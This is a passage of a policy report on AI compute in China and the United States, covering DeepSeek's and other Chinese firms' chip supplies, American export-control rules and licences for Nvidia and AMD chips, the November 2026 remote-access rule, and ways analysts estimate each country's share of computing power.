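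The account is plausible because hardware faults disrupt training more than inference. In training, one faulty chip or slow link can hold up thousands of other chips. Inference splits into many small jobs, and a failed job can run again elsewhere. Still, DeepSeek has not confirmed the account, and the two reports may share sources. A new model can also be late because its design performs worse than expected.

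DeepSeek kept preparing for Chinese hardware. In August 2025 it announced that a number format in its V3.1 model suited the next generation of domestic chips, and Chinese chip shares soared. Geopolitechs doubted that the announcement meant DeepSeek had committed to Chinese suppliers. DeepSeek released its V4 models in 2026.

The most detailed evidence about DeepSeek's own chips is a leaked transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors, which circulated in July 2026. Bloomberg (2026) could not verify it, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions. But people familiar with the company told Bloomberg that Liang had suspended a second fundraising round partly because online reports of what he had told investors annoyed him. He therefore probably said something similar to what is in the transcript, though some of the numbers may be wrong.

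iFeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H-equivalent" cards, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. If he meant H100s, OpenAI had 87 times as much compute at the end of 2025. Liang also claims to be following the Americans with a twentieth of their compute. But twenty times his stock would be only 400,000 H100 equivalents, less than any of the five leading American developers was using, so he may have been comparing only the compute for training or research.

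Liang said that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting chips for research. At about 2.5 H100e per GB300, 50,000 GB300s equal roughly 125,000 H100e, or six times what DeepSeek had. He considered large Ascend 950 systems a full substitute for Nvidia's, though they would cost somewhat more and arrive about two years later. But he would write off Huawei chips over three years, compared with five for Nvidia chips, because older Huawei chips would use too much power to be worth running.

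Huawei supplied DeepSeek with 16,000 Ascend 950s to get the software working, according to UDN's *DeepSeek內部交流會談話曝光 梁文鋒直指輝達「護城河正快速瓦解」*. By the four-to-one ratio given by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, these chips are equivalent to 4,000 Nvidia chips, or 8 per cent of what he needs for the large model. He described the supply as cooperation with Huawei and did not mention a government order. He also said the only remaining obstacle to Chinese chips was that factories could not make enough of them.

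State money for DeepSeek is equally uncertain. In May, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) named the Big Fund as an expected lead investor in a 70 billion yuan round, together with Alibaba and Tencent. The round closed in June at just over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to Jiemian News' *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). Liang put in about 20 billion and Tencent about 10 billion, so the state's share was at most about two fifths, even if no other private company invested.

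DeepSeek had more money than it could spend on chips. At the American cost of about $45,000 per H100 installed in a data centre, $7 billion would pay for roughly 155,000 of them, nearly eight times DeepSeek's stock. Liang told investors that he would like to spend it all within six months if he could find chips at a reasonable price. More state investment would not have solved the shortage, but approval to buy more H200s or priority access to Huawei's chips might have.

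### Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

The three largest Chinese internet companies have their own clouds and more ways to find compute:

| Company | Chinese chips | H200s, according to unnamed sources | Data centres abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Makes its own through its T-Head unit | Approval expected in July 2026 | Projects in Southeast Asia |
| ByteDance | Large user of Cambricon chips | 10,000 delivered by August 2026 | Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia |
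| Tencent | Part-owner of the chip designer Enflame | 10,000 delivered by August 2026 | Projects in Southeast Asia |
| DeepSeek | 16,000 Ascend 950s | Approval expected in July 2026 | No large site known |

ChinaTalk estimates that T-Head had sold 470,000 chips, or about 70,500 H100e. The chips are slow, and other companies use some of them, but their combined computing power is three and a half times that of DeepSeek's stock. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, also has a chip unit, Kunlunxin. A company that designs its own chips does not have to wait for Huawei's, though it still competes with Huawei for factory capacity and memory.

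Renting computing power abroad weakens Beijing's control as well as Washington's. When ByteDance uses American chips in Malaysia, the chips never pass through Chinese customs. The NDRC's condition on the H200 suggests that Beijing accepts this arrangement and may even prefer it. But China's rules on exporting personal data limit what Chinese companies can do on foreign machines, and the companies would lose access to those machines if Washington enforced a ban.

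The big companies also have far more users to serve. At a conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that daily demand already took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI and others could put huge resources into research, according to eWeek, which cited the *South China Morning Post*. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had not tried to keep the many users who arrived in early 2025. A small developer that turns away business can give a larger share of its chips to research, so chip ownership exaggerates Alibaba's advantage over DeepSeek. But Alibaba can still move chips from customers to research if it gives up the revenue, and DeepSeek has no comparable reserve.

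### Who gets Huawei's chips

Huawei sells Ascend chips to other companies, installs them in its own cloud and uses them to train its Pangu models. It doesn't publish how many chips go to each use. The best single figure comes from Tao Jingwen, a Huawei board member, who said in August 2025 that the company's cloud had installed more than 238,000 Ascend cards in Guizhou, a southern province with cheap electricity. Patel and colleagues put Ascend shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and expected 805,000 in 2025. If Huawei shipped at a steady pace, the Guizhou site held between a fifth and a quarter of all shipments from the start of 2024 to August 2025. Huawei's cloud as a whole had a larger share, since it has two other large bases, at Ulanqab and Wuhu.

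Huawei rents out some of that capacity. According to Geopolitechs, the number of customers renting Ascend chips through its cloud rose from 321 to 1,714 in a year. If they had shared the Guizhou cards equally, each would have had about 140. Some surely had thousands, but the customers included banks, carmakers and state-owned companies that don't train frontier models. According to Tao's figures, the cards were as fast as the older Ascend 910B, which is about a third as fast as an H100. The whole site therefore had about 80,000 H100e, less than a third of Colossus 1's capacity.

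The government may influence the supply of computing power more by allocating chip production than by allocating data centre capacity. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that officials had begun to intervene in how SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, divided its output, giving Huawei priority. The report also relies on unnamed sources, but if correct, it describes the clearest known case of the Chinese state rationing AI hardware. The intervention favours Huawei as a chip designer, and Huawei then chooses its own customers. Cambricon and its buyers, including ByteDance, would lose some of the production capacity that Huawei gained.

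People in the industry disagree about whether computing power is scarce. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted a surplus in a talk to programming contestants in November 2025 (Caixin Global, 2025). Liang told DeepSeek's investors in 2026 that factories could not make enough chips. Ren sells chips, and Liang was asking for money to buy them, so each had a reason to emphasize his view. Both could be right if China has plenty of old chips in remote data centres but too few new ones in large clusters. How long the shortage of new chips lasts may depend on memory, and Huawei has announced two types of its own HBM for the Ascend 950.

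### Can Beijing pool the country's compute?

No public evidence puts any Chinese developer near the 60 per cent of national compute that the leading-project example gave the top one. That example assumed, as American commentators often do, that the Chinese state could put most of the country's chips behind one developer. DeepSeek's 20,000 H100 equivalents would be about 2 per cent of what Chinese companies own. ByteDance and Alibaba certainly have larger shares.

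A big enough cluster is technically possible. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips so closely that they work much like one computer, and Huawei says it can link 432 of these systems into a cluster of about 160,000 chips. At rated speed, that cluster would equal about 120,000 H100e, close to what Liang wants for his large model. A government could change what DeepSeek is able to train by reserving such a cluster for it. The cluster would use about a fifth of Huawei's estimated output for 2025 and would still be less than half the size of Colossus 1.

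So far Beijing has divided scarce chips among several developers. It let ByteDance and Tencent have equal numbers of H200s and put at least two more companies on its list. Each company gets some chips, but none gets enough to catch up with the Americans. The planners may not know which developer will succeed. They also have reason not to upset companies that employ hundreds of thousands of people and run much of the country's commerce.

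Local governments have scattered the hardware further. After ChatGPT appeared, many of them backed AI data centres in the hope of attracting industry, but some lacked both customers and the staff to run them. In March 2025, *MIT Technology Review* cited a claim in Chinese media that up to 80 per cent of the newly built capacity was idle. Reuters reported a utilisation rate of 20 to 30 per cent that July. Both figures are rough, and a data centre can be idle because its chips are old, its network is slow or its owner only wanted a subsidy. High vacancy therefore doesn't mean that DeepSeek could use the idle chips if it had access to them.

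The national computing network is meant to put such capacity to use. In February 2022 the NDRC and three other bodies approved eight hubs, including Guizhou, under a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which moves computing work from the crowded coast to provinces with cheap land and power. In 2025 the industry ministry set a goal of connecting public computing centres across the country under common standards by 2028, so that a customer in Shanghai could rent spare chips in Gansu.

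Such a network would work well for inference and small experiments but less well for the largest training runs, because the chips are far apart and come from many makers. Besides Huawei, ChinaTalk lists nine Chinese suppliers whose chips add up to about 204,000 H100e, and most of these designs need their own software. Training on several of them in different provinces would be much harder than what SpaceX faced with three types of Nvidia chip in one building.

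DeepSeek already benefits from a looser form of pooling. It publishes its models' parameters, so Huawei's cloud and others can run them on their own chips. Liang told investors that he hoped they would, and that his only worry was that they might set the models up badly. When other companies serve users, DeepSeek has more compute left for research, without the government having to reallocate chips. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers took up open language models much faster than American developers did around the time of major American export controls, which suggests that many of them see sharing as a way to cope with scarce hardware. But sharing finished models can't supply the large cluster needed to train new ones.

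Commercial deals could concentrate computing power in fewer companies than government planning has. Liang expects fewer Chinese companies to train large models from scratch, since there are too many now. Those that stop could rent or sell their chips to those that continue, much as SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Tencent, which has its own cloud and has invested about 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek, could supply DeepSeek with chips even if no other developer quits.

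## American export rules and the licences granted to Chinese companies

Washington has to license the sale of Nvidia's chips before Beijing can decide which Chinese companies may buy them. The first American rules were based mainly on the chip's speed, and most Chinese companies could freely buy any chip below the limit. Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security has judged sales of some faster chips case by case, so its officials now influence how much computing power Tencent gets compared with Alibaba.

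### Speed limits and the chips that fit under them

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832.

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send China any chip that had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, narrowly met both thresholds. Because the rule covered only chips that met both, Nvidia could keep selling the H800, which had the same TPP as the H100 but slower links.

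The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the rule replaced link speed with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was 4,800 or more, regardless of link speed. Smaller chips needed one if they reached a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 5.92, so a company could not avoid the rule by selling several small, dense chips instead of one big one. Sellers had to notify BIS before selling slower chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 if their density was 3.2 or more.

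Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fall below the performance range covered by US export rules. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368 and its performance density is about 2.9. Neither measure counted memory speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100 has.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,000 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
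| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Free to sell until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Free to sell until April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 or more | 8,000 | BIS presumes that it will refuse |

The 2023 rule also made licence requirements depend on where a buyer had its headquarters. BIS repeated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that since November 2023 a seller has needed a licence to supply such items to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese chipmakers need for their own products.

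### The worldwide rule that never took hold

A buyer in a third country could still pass chips on to China or rent them out. In its last week, the Biden administration tried to address this with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country.

Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries: eighteen allies that could buy without limit, China and other countries under American arms embargoes, which could expect refusal, and all remaining countries, which each had a default allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 50,000 H100s. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) adds that a small buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year,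 about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large cloud companies could get a single approval for data centres in many countries if they kept at least three quarters of their controlled chips in the United States and allied or partner countries.

This rule would have let Washington ration AI chips for most of the world. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

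In the meantime BIS relied on warnings, and Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* lists two from May 2025. BIS told companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American law, because Huawei might have made them with controlled technology. It also told chip suppliers to treat a data centre's training of models for Chinese companies as a possible sign of weapons or military-intelligence work. The second warning gave suppliers a reason to ask questions but did not forbid Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

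### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed an export licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July the administration reversed itself and promised licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that the government expected 15 per cent of the revenue in return. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter after licences became available, so the government's share would have been about $7.5 million.

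On 8 December 2025, Trump went further, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 per cent. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, which makes it suitable for training large models as well as for inference.

The government can collect the 25 per cent through a tariff. The payment is often described as a condition of the export rule, and Business Today places it in the rule of January 2026, but the text of that rule contains no mention of a payment. The rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country first. On entry they are subject to the 25 per cent tariff that Trump imposed on 14 January, and they don't qualify for the exemption for American data centres. Collecting the money on import has a legal advantage, because the US Constitution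 forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports.

### Putting American customers first

While chips are scarce, every H200 that goes to China might otherwise have gone to an American buyer. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act to address this. Under the bill, a company that wanted to sell advanced chips to China or another embargoed country would first have to offer them to American buyers. It would also have to certify that no American order was waiting, that the export would not create a backlog, and that the foreign customer got no better price or terms.

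The Senate passed the proposal in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it from the final text in December, within days of Trump's decision on the H200. Nvidia had lobbied against it and denied that its foreign sales deprived Americans of chips. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon and Microsoft supported it. Both are large buyers of Nvidia chips and would have had priority over their Chinese competitors.

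The bill's effect on exports would have depended on chip supply. In a severe shortage, some American buyer would have taken almost any H200, so the right of first refusal would have worked much like a ban. If supply had been plentiful, the bill would only have delayed exports. Even in a shortage, it would hardly have affected the H20, because few Americans wanted a chip that slow.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, includes a weaker version of the same idea. BIS had presumed that it would refuse applications to send such chips to China. It now decides case by case if the exporter meets these conditions:

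| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 GB/s | An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment |
| Total sent to China no more than half of what American customers have received | The exporter's shipment figures |
| No delay to American orders, and no factory capacity diverted from American customers | The exporter's certificate and supporting data |
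| No military or weapons use, including over a network | Statements from the exporter and checks by the buyer |
| A list of planned remote users from China, Russia and six other places | The buyer, through the exporter |
| Physical security at the data centre | The exporter's description |

The GAIN AI Act would have let American buyers claim chips bound for China. The January rule gives no such right, even to a start-up that can't get chips. It relies on Nvidia or AMD to certify that the exports won't disrupt American orders, and on BIS to check.

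The condition on production capacity also covers only chip factories, so a memory shortage counts against an export only if it delays an American order. Yet memory supply limited chip production more than factory capacity did in 2025, and an H200 uses high-bandwidth memory that could go into a newer chip for an American customer.

The volume limit is more generous than it looks, because it compares China's total with everything American customers have bought since the model went on sale. If they have received two million H200s, a million can go to China even if American purchases have since stopped. But a new chip made only for China could not qualify, because it would have no American sales.

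The rule covers only chips for users in China or Macau. BIS continued to presume that it would refuse licences for Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere, but Chinese planners reportedly wanted most of their companies' H200s to stay outside the mainland. The licences BIS was willing to grant could therefore be of limited use to those planners. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the policy since November as case-by-case review for companies headquartered in China too, which may have reduced the conflict.

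### The licence records as an allocation

American law normally keeps export licence applications confidential, but the responsible committee of Congress may release them if it determines that withholding them would be against the national interest. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used this power on 19 November 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

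The applications date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The table combines the approvals reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* with Business Today's report of what each company requested. The last two columns and the row for other buyers are calculated from those figures.

| Buyer | Sought | Approved | Share of request | Share of all approvals |
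|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 150,000 | 100% | 17% |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 100% | 5% |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | About 2.25 million | 607,868 | 27% | 69% |
| Total | 3.4 million | 879,868 | 26% | 100% |

Tencent received permission for twice as many chips as Alibaba, although Alibaba had asked for more than six times as many as Tencent. If BIS had approved Alibaba's request at the average rate, the company would have received permission for about 246,000 chips. Intentionally or not, BIS therefore changed the balance, on paper, between two of China's largest developers.

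The reason isn't clear from the totals. Officials may have trusted Tencent's safeguards more. Alibaba may have asked for far more than it expected to get, or several sellers may have applied to supply the same order. BIS may also have left some of Alibaba's applications undecided in May. Not every company could have received all the chips it requested, because exports were limited to half of American deliveries. If all the requested chips had been H200s, filling every request would have required American customers to receive 6.8 million of them, equal to a third of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

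The licences were large by Chinese standards. Tencent's 150,000 chips would have at least seven times the computing power of DeepSeek's entire stock of chips. Alibaba's 75,000 would be slightly more than the total its T-Head unit is estimated to have sold. Tencent's approval exceeds the earlier reported limit of about 100,000 chips per company, unless its subsidiaries counted separately.

Business Today notes that the records don't show which chip model each company applied to buy. The approved chips would equal about 880,000 H100e if all were H200s, or about 1.16 million if all were MI325Xs.

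About 2 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 ended up in China. With nothing else changed, even the lower figure of another 880,000 would have cut the national compute ratio from 7.2 to 5.0 and, at a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, shortened China's delay by about five months. The full 3.4 million would have cut the ratio to 2.7 and halved the delay.

### Military lists and the committee's allegations

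Mast objected most to the buyers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military, and they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by Outlook India, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review.

The criticism is weaker for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD than for Tencent. The Pentagon listed Tencent in January 2025, well before the company received its licence. It added the other three in February 2026 but withdrew the listing almost at once, and restored it only in June, after BIS had approved their chip purchases.

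The list mainly restricts what the Pentagon buys, and a listed company is not automatically a "military end user" under the export rules. BIS could therefore approve Tencent without breaking its own rule. But the rule forbids military use, and BIS has no easy way to check what Tencent does with 150,000 chips inside China.

The committee also alleges that Nvidia's applications relied on companies that may be fronts for chip smuggling. Being named on an application doesn't show that a company smuggled anything or that BIS approved a sale through it.

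The Commerce Department replied that its licensing follows the January rule, which replaced the presumption of refusal and added substantial security requirements. Nvidia stressed the "strict conditions and limited volumes" of its licences and said it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. AMD told reporters it obeys American export law.

### How many chips arrived

Deliveries fell far short of the approvals. Outlook India cites a Reuters report that about ten companies had clearance by May 2026 but had received nothing. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received 10,000 chips each in August.

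Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200 chips to China in the three months to October, which suggests it delivered roughly 80,000 of them. These sales made up 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, up from less than 1 per cent in the previous quarter. Nvidia had therefore probably delivered less than 15 per cent of the approved total before it halted shipments, though the average price is uncertain and AMD's deliveries are unknown.

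By the same calculation, 80,000 H100e would shorten China's delay by about two weeks, compared with five months for the full approved total. Most of that difference depended on decisions by Beijing and finally by Nvidia, and on the time taken by testing and paperwork. Since companies can leave a licence unused, the approvals are a better measure of what Washington would allow than of what China gained. They could still matter if they remain valid and Nvidia resumes sales.

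### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as American controls on China tightened. Some data centres in these countries serve Chinese customers remotely.

For years, renting computing capacity to Chinese companies seemed to be legal. The October 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not specify whether that included a company that only rented computing capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security had also advised cloud companies that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology.

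Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company with facilities in Malaysia. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, which NPR reported, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export violations and asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In 2025 American officials inspected the company's site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. By June 2025 Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

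Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers to investigate internally. The government has not shown in court that the company diverted any chips. Business Today reports that members of Congress are also pressing Kessler on whether Nvidia intervened in a smuggling investigation. That allegation is also unproven.

If Megaspeed did divert chips, that would have been illegal under the old rules too. Renting was the harder problem. Prosecuting smugglers would not stop it, because a customer could rent thousands of restricted chips while following the rules as most lawyers read them.

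### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS filed an interim rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale writes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that this wording suggests officials disagreed about issuing the rule.

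A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single site or to linked sites that share work. The limit equals about 760 H100s, less than 4 per cent of DeepSeek's stock. Any cluster large enough to train a frontier model would exceed it many times over. A Chinese company could still rent smaller blocks in unconnected data centres, which would be enough for inference but not for one large training run.

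The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand installs 10,000 chips for local customers and later rents half of them to Alibaba, the operator needs permission, even if it bought the chips from someone else. The rule also covers a middleman elsewhere who trains a model for a Chinese client. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

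Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, whoever will use them. Sales to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month on what it sent and to whom. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which must wait for BIS to approve a licence.

Oracle, which serves ByteDance from a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, can bring more chips into that data centre without the country licence, as long as its supplier files the reports. But WilmerHale finds no exception to the limit on Chinese tenants for data centres that American companies run, so Oracle would need BIS's approval to keep supplying ByteDance with more than 760 H100s' worth of capacity.

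A data centre may serve Chinese companies without a licence if they use it only for systems that rank or recommend products and content, and if the supplier notifies BIS. This exemption could help ByteDance, because TikTok's recommendation system might qualify. A&O Shearman points out that the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The same chips can do both kinds of work, so operators would have to monitor what their customers run.

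BIS will judge the new applications case by case, so it could let one Chinese developer stay in a Malaysian data centre and make another leave. It similarly approved a larger share of some Chinese developers' requests for H200s than of others'.

### Doubts about the rule's legal basis

The rule may not last in its present form. BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it lacked the power to regulate those services without the bill, and notes that the bill has not become law. BIS can answer that the rule regulates the use of chips already subject to its controls, and that putting them to a forbidden use counts as a transfer of the goods.

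BIS also claims that some of this renting was already illegal. It interprets the 2023 rule as requiring a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites operators who broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deployments "contestable". They conflict with advice that cloud companies had relied on, and the operator of a data centre built for one Chinese tenant in 2024 could now face penalties.

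A court challenge would be difficult. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises these rules, exempts them from public consultation and from the usual route to judicial review. An operator might have to wait until BIS penalised it and then argue that the law did not cover its service.

Enforcement also depends on foreign governments. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their export-control status. The United States has more leverage over Malaysia than over China, but Malaysia gains investment and jobs from data centres with Chinese tenants.

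### Chips in the trade talks

The US government introduced chip controls as a security measure and later used some of them in trade negotiations. It restricted sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, during a tariff war in which China had limited exports of the rare-earth magnets that American factories need. When the administration let sales resume in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on magnets.

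In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions on its Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence for American technology, to firms at least half owned by companies on the list. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to suspend both measures for a year. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the BIS rule until 9 November 2026. BIS has since extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

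The H200 decision came less than six weeks after that meeting. It improved relations with Beijing, but Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it, and the administration argued that Chinese developers should keep depending on American chips. China then discouraged its companies from buying the H200, which suggests it had not badly wanted the concession.

Bargaining over the controls makes them less predictable. Between April and August 2025, the H20 went from legal to restricted to licensed in exchange for a share of the revenue. A Chinese developer planning a cluster two years ahead has to allow for another reversal, which makes Huawei's slower chips more attractive. American negotiators gain something to offer when China restricts rare earths, but each trade gives Beijing a reason to threaten new restrictions when it wants a chip rule lifted.

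Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The remote-access rule took effect and Mast released the licence records the same day. Washington had extended one concession, the suspension of the ownership rule, while restricting Chinese access to chips abroad. Trade diplomacy evidently doesn't decide every control, particularly when Congress and the public are paying attention to Nvidia.

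### What Congress may still change

The executive branch made the rules on the H200 and remote access and can change them without a vote in Congress. Several bills would make that harder. GAIN would write the priority for American buyers into law. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Mast sponsored and his committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed the same month, would settle most of the doubt about BIS's authority over rented chips.

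None of the three bills is known to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then has to start again. In the remaining weeks, the most likely way to pass one is to attach it to the annual defence bill, which is how GAIN got through the Senate in 2025. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, told NPR to expect further investigations. The remote-access rule is open for public comment until mid-January, and BIS can revise it afterwards.

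## Estimates of American and Chinese computing power

The effect of 880,000 licensed chips would depend on how many chips each country already has. Published estimates of the American lead range from 5:1 to about 16:1. Much of the spread comes from how analysts assign chips to countries. A chip can count as Chinese because it is located in China, owned by a Chinese company, or used by one.

### How analysts count chips

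Most counts start with a chip designer's reported revenue, which analysts divide by an estimated price per chip. This is how Nvidia's $2.4 billion of H200 sales became an estimate of about 80,000 chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, applies this method to whole product lines and also draws on outside estimates of volume. Its database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which supply the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. However, leaving out the smaller Chinese designers lowers China's total. Epoch AI uses capital spending, company disclosures and its own studies of data centres to estimate who bought the chips.

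Analysts use customs records of the value and type of imported goods to estimate how many AI chips a country has imported, then add domestic production. The records can show which country a server reached, but not who rents it afterwards.

Analysts can also list known clusters. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, the Top500 ranking of supercomputers and records of notable AI models. They kept only systems with at least 1 per cent of the leading system's performance at the time, and they estimate that they found 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Google, for example, hardly publicises its TPU clusters, and Chinese owners also disclose little. Staff at America's Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as a lower bound. They leave China out of their chart of planned clusters because they know too little about its plans.

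Analysts check these methods with satellite images of individual sites.

### Why the published ratios differ

| Date | Method | What it counts | US share | Chinese share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | List of known clusters | Location, for 10–20% of world capacity | 75% | 15% | 5.0 |
| End of 2025 | Chip sales and company accounts | Ownership, without smuggled or rented chips | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | Just over 5% | About 14 |
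| April 2026 | Tally of every source of chips | Use, including smuggled chips and chips rented abroad | At most 86% | 14% | At most 6.1 |
| October 2026 | Customs records and domestic production | Where chips sold since 2022 ended up | 72% | About 10% | 7.2 |
| October 2026 | Estimate by the Institute for Progress | Compute for training | Not stated | Not stated | About 16 |

The ownership and customs figures nearly agree once smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers are added to the ownership count. That count shows Chinese companies with just over 5 per cent of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, or slightly more than 1 million. The customs count in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share at about 10 per cent, or 2 million if the same total applies. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled chips at 660,000 H100e, and the smaller designers' chips add about 204,000.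 Including both raises the ownership figure to about 1.9 million, or nearly 10 per cent.

This explanation works only if the customs data include most of the smuggled chips. They may well include them, because selling these chips is legal in China and importers have less to fear from Chinese customs officers than from American ones. But the two counts cover different periods, so the close match may be partly luck.

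The cluster list probably gives China too large a share. It dates from early 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the share Chinese companies own has fallen over time. The missing TPUs would also inflate China's share, since TPUs made up almost a fifth of world compute at the end of 2025. If a list missed all of them, a country with 10 per cent of the world's compute would appear to have about 12.5 per cent. Unlisted Chinese clusters would instead make China's share look too small, and Pilz and colleagues consider their overall distribution broadly representative.

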